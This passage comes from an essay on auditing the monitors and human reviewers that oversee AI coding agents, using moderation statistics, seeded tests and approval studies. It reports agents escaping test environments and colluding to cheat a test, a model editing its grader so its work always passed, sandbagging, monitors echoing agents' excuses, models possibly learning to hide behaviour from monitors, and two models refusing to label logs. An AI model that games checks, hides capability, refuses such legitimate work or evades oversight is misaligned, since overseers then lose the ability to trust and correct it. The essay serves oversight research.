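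Meta has since also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A rise in mistakes could therefore come from the new model, the smaller teams or both.

Meta could separate these causes by cutting review one quarter earlier in one language than in another, while keeping the rules, thresholds and model the same in both. Independent experts would then judge random samples of removals from each language, before and after the first cut. If precision is normally 90%, samples of about 1,250 removals per language per quarter, or 5,000 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop caused by the cut.

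## Lessons for people who audit flags on AI systems

AI companies now run pipelines much like those Facebook and TikTok built, except that the items under review come from AI systems instead of users. For example, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software for someone) can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. A monitor (a classifier for AI behaviour) scores each action separately or reads the whole transcript of what the agent saw, wrote and did. People then check what the monitor flags.

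OpenAI monitors its own agents this way. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers that come before human responders: probes of a model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) describes an earlier version, which had analysed tens of millions of coding runs in the five months to March 2026. About 1,000 runs triggered a moderate alert that people had to review, many of them because of deliberate tests, and none triggered the most severe alert. If there were 30 million runs, people reviewed about one in 30,000, compared with one post in 250 in the million-post example. Like Facebook's proactive rate, these counts don't show what the monitor missed.

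### What carries over from moderation

| Moderation | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Post | Action, output or whole transcript |
| Classifier | Monitor |
| Automatic removal | Blocking an action or stopping the run |
| Reviewer | Safety staff, or a user who approves an agent's commands |
| User report | Complaint from a user, or a warning from an employee |
| Appeal | A user overriding a block |
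| Missed post | Bad transcript that nobody flagged |

Precision, recall and prevalence work the same way for flags on AI systems, and auditors also need to state what each rate counts. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents used a shared message board to try to cheat on a test, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 agents produced 700 bad transcripts but were part of one incident. A monitor that flagged only seven of the transcripts would have a recall of about 1% per transcript, but it would give staff seven chances to notice the attack.

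Staff also have to act on opportunities to spot a problem. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several opportunities to spot the activity, and that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May. Auditors who measure recall only at the monitor would count such a case as a success.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The events that worry AI developers most may be far rarer than anything moderators look for. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, about one tweet in 345 was hateful. Nobody knows how often an agent sabotages its user's work, but the rate could be one in a million or lower. Lesser misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test, is more common and easier to measure with the methods used to audit posts.

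Often nobody reports the problem, either. A user may complain about a rude answer, but nobody is watching an agent that works alone overnight, and a user who receives faked test results may be delighted with them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a partial substitute from OpenAI, in which reasoning models study how users respond in order to find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. This depends on the user noticing that something went wrong. Appeals are scarcer still. A user can object when a monitor blocks a useful command, but nobody appeals a silent alert about a finished run, so there are no reversals from which to calculate a minimum number of false alarms.

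Correct answers take much longer to establish. A reviewer can judge most posts in under a minute, but some agents leave transcripts of several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reading one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced about 1,300 transcripts when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and many were this long. It had AI agents do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

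METR warned that its AI agents might have made errors that its staff hadn't caught. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If a person checks a flag by reading an AI summary, the summary may therefore repeat the agent's own excuse.

Finally, the monitored AI system can adapt. Social media users also adapt, for example by inventing new slang, but they do so separately and at their own pace. A developer that trains a model to avoid a monitor's flags could teach every copy at once to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Flags would then fall while harm stayed the same or grew, much as user reports can fall when people tire of reporting. OpenAI's account of its monitoring covers how to avoid giving models an incentive to hide their behaviour.

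AI developers have one great advantage in that they can keep complete logs. They can draw a random sample of everything an agent did, with its instructions attached, and run next year's monitor on this year's transcripts. Tonneau and colleagues, by contrast, had no record of tweets that disappeared in the first ten minutes. But the logs have to be complete, because if 0.1% of 10 million runs leave no transcript, a handful of bad runs could go unseen among those 10,000.

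### Ten bad transcripts in 10 million

Suppose an AI developer has 10 million transcripts, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. A second screen, independent of the monitor, reads only the flagged transcripts, catches 90% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Reviewers then judge the transcripts that the second screen also flags. As in the million-post example, they catch 85% of violations and wrongly condemn 5% of innocent items.

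| After this stage | Transcripts left | Bad | Harmless | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10,000,000 | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Monitor | 10,009 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Second screen | 108 | 8 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Reviewers | 12 | 7 | 5 | 58% |

The second screen makes human review practical. At ten minutes per flag, checking all 10,009 flags would take about 1,670 hours, while checking the 108 left after the second screen takes 18 hours. The screen should also make reviewers more accurate, because it raises the share of flags that are real from fewer than one in 1,000 to about one in 13, and people miss more when targets are very rare. However, it loses one more bad transcript on average.

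All of this depends on the two screens making different mistakes. If both models flag routine file deletions as sabotage, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, reviewers get about 5,000 flags instead of 108.

Shared misses are harder to notice. The second model screens only what the monitor flags, so it can't catch the one bad transcript in ten that the monitor misses. The developer could instead run both models on every transcript and send people whatever either one flags. If the models' errors were independent, together they would miss only 1% of bad transcripts, but they would raise about 100,000 more false alarms. If both models miss the same transcripts, people would have the extra false alarms to review and still wouldn't see the bad transcripts that the monitor missed.

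A high pass rate at the second stage can even be a sign that the two models share a weakness. Such models will agree on nearly every correct flag, because the same cases are easy for both. Estimating misses from their overlap, as in mark and recapture, would then overstate the recall of both.

The false alarm rate in the example may also be optimistic. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on METR's MALT dataset, a collection of agent transcripts. People had labelled the transcripts for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In a typical case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

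A 5% false alarm rate would produce 500,000 false alarms across the 10 million transcripts. Hall and Thompson's results were much less extreme because misbehaviour was much more common. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is what those error rates would produce if about 3% of transcripts were bad. It adds that all the sandbagging cases were synthetic, so the 80% figure may not hold for a model that hides its abilities without being told to.

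Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough where every case matters but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimates are useful only when misbehaviour is fairly common. If the true rate is 3%, the developer can correct for a 5% false alarm rate and get a usable estimate. If the true rate is one in a million, 10 million transcripts would contain about 10 cases, but an error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false alarm rate would shift the estimate by 1,000.

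Two of the newest models tested, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs at all. An auditing pipeline needs a rule for such refusals. If it records them as "no flag", a transcript that a model refused to label will look the same as one it labeled harmless.

### Why clean samples prove so little

The developer might check the unflagged transcripts by having experts read a random sample of 10,000. If they find nothing wrong, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/n, where n is the sample size, or 0.03% here. Among 10 million transcripts, that still allows up to about 3,000 bad ones. A clean sample would also do little to show whether the monitor had missed one transcript or 500, since even 500 misses would leave a 61% chance of finding none.

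A bigger sample isn't a practical solution, because people would have to read about 2.6 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10 missed ones.

Seeded cases avoid the problem because the developer knows how many there are. If the monitor's true recall is about 90%, roughly 140 seeded bad transcripts are enough to measure it to within five percentage points, however rare real cases are. Seeded cases measure recall only for the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to include, so developers still need random samples to find new kinds.

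If the developer planted all 140 seeds in one batch, about 113 would pass both screens and join the 108 real flags in the reviewers' queue. More than half of the transcripts in the queue would then be bad, and reviewers would probably catch more of them than they normally do. The developer could limit this effect by withdrawing all but ten of the seeds after the second screen, which would raise the share of bad transcripts only from 7.5% to about 15%.

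### People who approve an agent's commands

Anthropic has run the largest public test of people as overseers of AI agents. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

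Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often they are wrong, because if 999 commands in 1,000 are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve even more of them. Anthropic's better reason for suspecting inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently read some things closely, though plans also give people more to disagree about.

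To measure misses, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
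|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently hard for people to catch too, so adding human approval would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

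Signal detection theory suggests that people had some trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but that the main problem was their strong reluctance to refuse. If we use the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject as the testers' false alarm rate, d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, is about 0.8, and c, which measures reluctance to refuse, is about 1.5. Radiologists reading mammograms in a working clinic had a d′ of 1.37 and a c of only 0.16. The comparison is rough because the testers' hit rate and false alarm rate come from different groups of people, and some of the rejected prompts were presumably dangerous.

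Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but people who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning session lengths at random. Developers working on their own code might be more careful than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose.

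Anthropic provides little evidence about false alarms. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The closest evidence comes from one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. This suggests the classifier blocks few actions, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

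Real sessions showed a difference in the same direction as the test, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

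### Sending people the doubtful cases

People did better in a Google DeepMind study in which they judged only the cases where an AI system had low confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had the system and hundreds of online workers check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The system searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that answer.

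The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

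This arrangement has the same weakness as a moderation queue. By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. No person saw those sentences, so even perfect workers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping the workers with the AI's output, from search results alone to a full explanation with a verdict and a confidence score. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, to 73.3% compared with 69.3% for workers without help. When workers also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also misled them.

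In a larger follow-up, the combined accuracy of workers and the AI reached 91.3% when the workers had the quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the comparison group had done the task earlier, when workers were less experienced. In a later round, unaided workers had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their answers with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the full explanation with verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than no help.

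The harm from seeing the verdict is therefore better established than the benefit of seeing the evidence. Neither result comes from a search for rare events, since factual errors are common. The workers also weren't experts, and the sentences weren't written to deceive them. Jain and colleagues show that people can improve the accuracy of a stronger AI system when they get the right cases, but they don't show how well safety staff would do on a queue in which 100 of 108 flags are false.

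### Five design rules

Each rule below has a label that names its strongest support. "Inferred" means the rule follows from arithmetic or indirect evidence and no published trial has tested it.

1. Sample the unflagged transcripts (tested in moderation). Random samples showed how much Bluesky and Twitter had missed. In AI oversight, they can measure misbehaviour that occurs in at least one transcript in 1,000 or so, and they may reveal a kind that nobody had thought to seed. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks. Developers should publish the sample size with the result.

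2. Seed known cases (tested on AI systems). Anthropic's altered prompts measured both the people and the classifier. Whoever tunes the monitor shouldn't see all the seeds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, first gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier and then retested the improved version on attacks that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate on real traffic. Seeds also have to look like real work, since a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats this awareness as an issue for its own evaluations.

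3. Hide the machine's verdict from some reviewers (tested on AI systems). Jain and colleagues found the benefit and the harm in fact-checking, so each developer should measure both in its own queue. As in an audit of removals, the developer should mix in some unflagged transcripts. With very long transcripts, someone has to point reviewers to the right passage, which is itself a hint. Pointing to a few passages in every transcript, flagged or not, would weaken the hint.

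4. Fix an error budget in advance (inferred). Suppose the developer promises that its whole pipeline, reviewers included, will catch at least 80% of seeded cases. Over a year it plants 200 and catches 138, or 69%, with an interval of about 63% to 75%. It has missed its target and has to say so. Without the promise, it could have described 69% as a good result. Misses that come to light later raise the minimum number of errors, as reversals do in moderation.

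5. Cap reviewers' load (inferred). The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is suggestive, but no trial has assigned overseers of AI systems to heavier and lighter loads at random. Users also lighten the load themselves if nobody else does. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. When flags exceed what reviewers can read carefully, the developer should raise a threshold and count the transcripts that nobody read as unreviewed. Asking reviewers to hurry hides the same shortfall in their error rate.

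### When people are the weakest layer

All five rules depend on human review being worth protecting, which may stop being true as models improve. If a dangerous command in Anthropic's test had stayed blocked only when both the classifier and the tester objected to it, the pipeline would have stopped 137 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937. The reviewers in the 10-million-transcript example are much better, but the last stage still misses about one of the eight bad transcripts it receives. A model that caught 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate would miss fewer and misjudge one harmless transcript instead of five.

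In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people also tended to lower accuracy when the AI alone was better than they were. Sending people only the doubtful cases avoids that for now. But the 280 sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI made up less than 15% of the total, and a stronger model would probably leave fewer of them.

However, people who check flags may do better than Anthropic's figure suggests. Its testers saw routine prompts, almost none of which were dangerous. A reviewer who knows that two models have already flagged a transcript, and that about one in 13 such flags is real, has much more reason to look closely. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

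Other reasons to keep people involved don't depend on their average accuracy. Jain and colleagues argue that people and AI have different weaknesses, so behaviour that fools one may not fool the other, and that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Sabotage is a particular concern if the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it, because a model that protected another could still judge every other case correctly.

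That argument supports having people in the pipeline, but not necessarily giving them the final say on every flag. They may do more good by writing the rules, choosing the seeds, reading random samples and deciding what to do about a confirmed case. If they keep the final say, the developer can require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag that both models rate as severe.

Developers can test whether their reviewers have become the weakest layer by giving the same seeded flags, some bad and some harmless, to the reviewers and to a model that had no part in raising them. With about 140 bad cases for each side, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 85% and catching 95%. The developer should include cases from outside the model's training and some in which the agent offers a convincing excuse, because the model is most likely to get these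 wrong.
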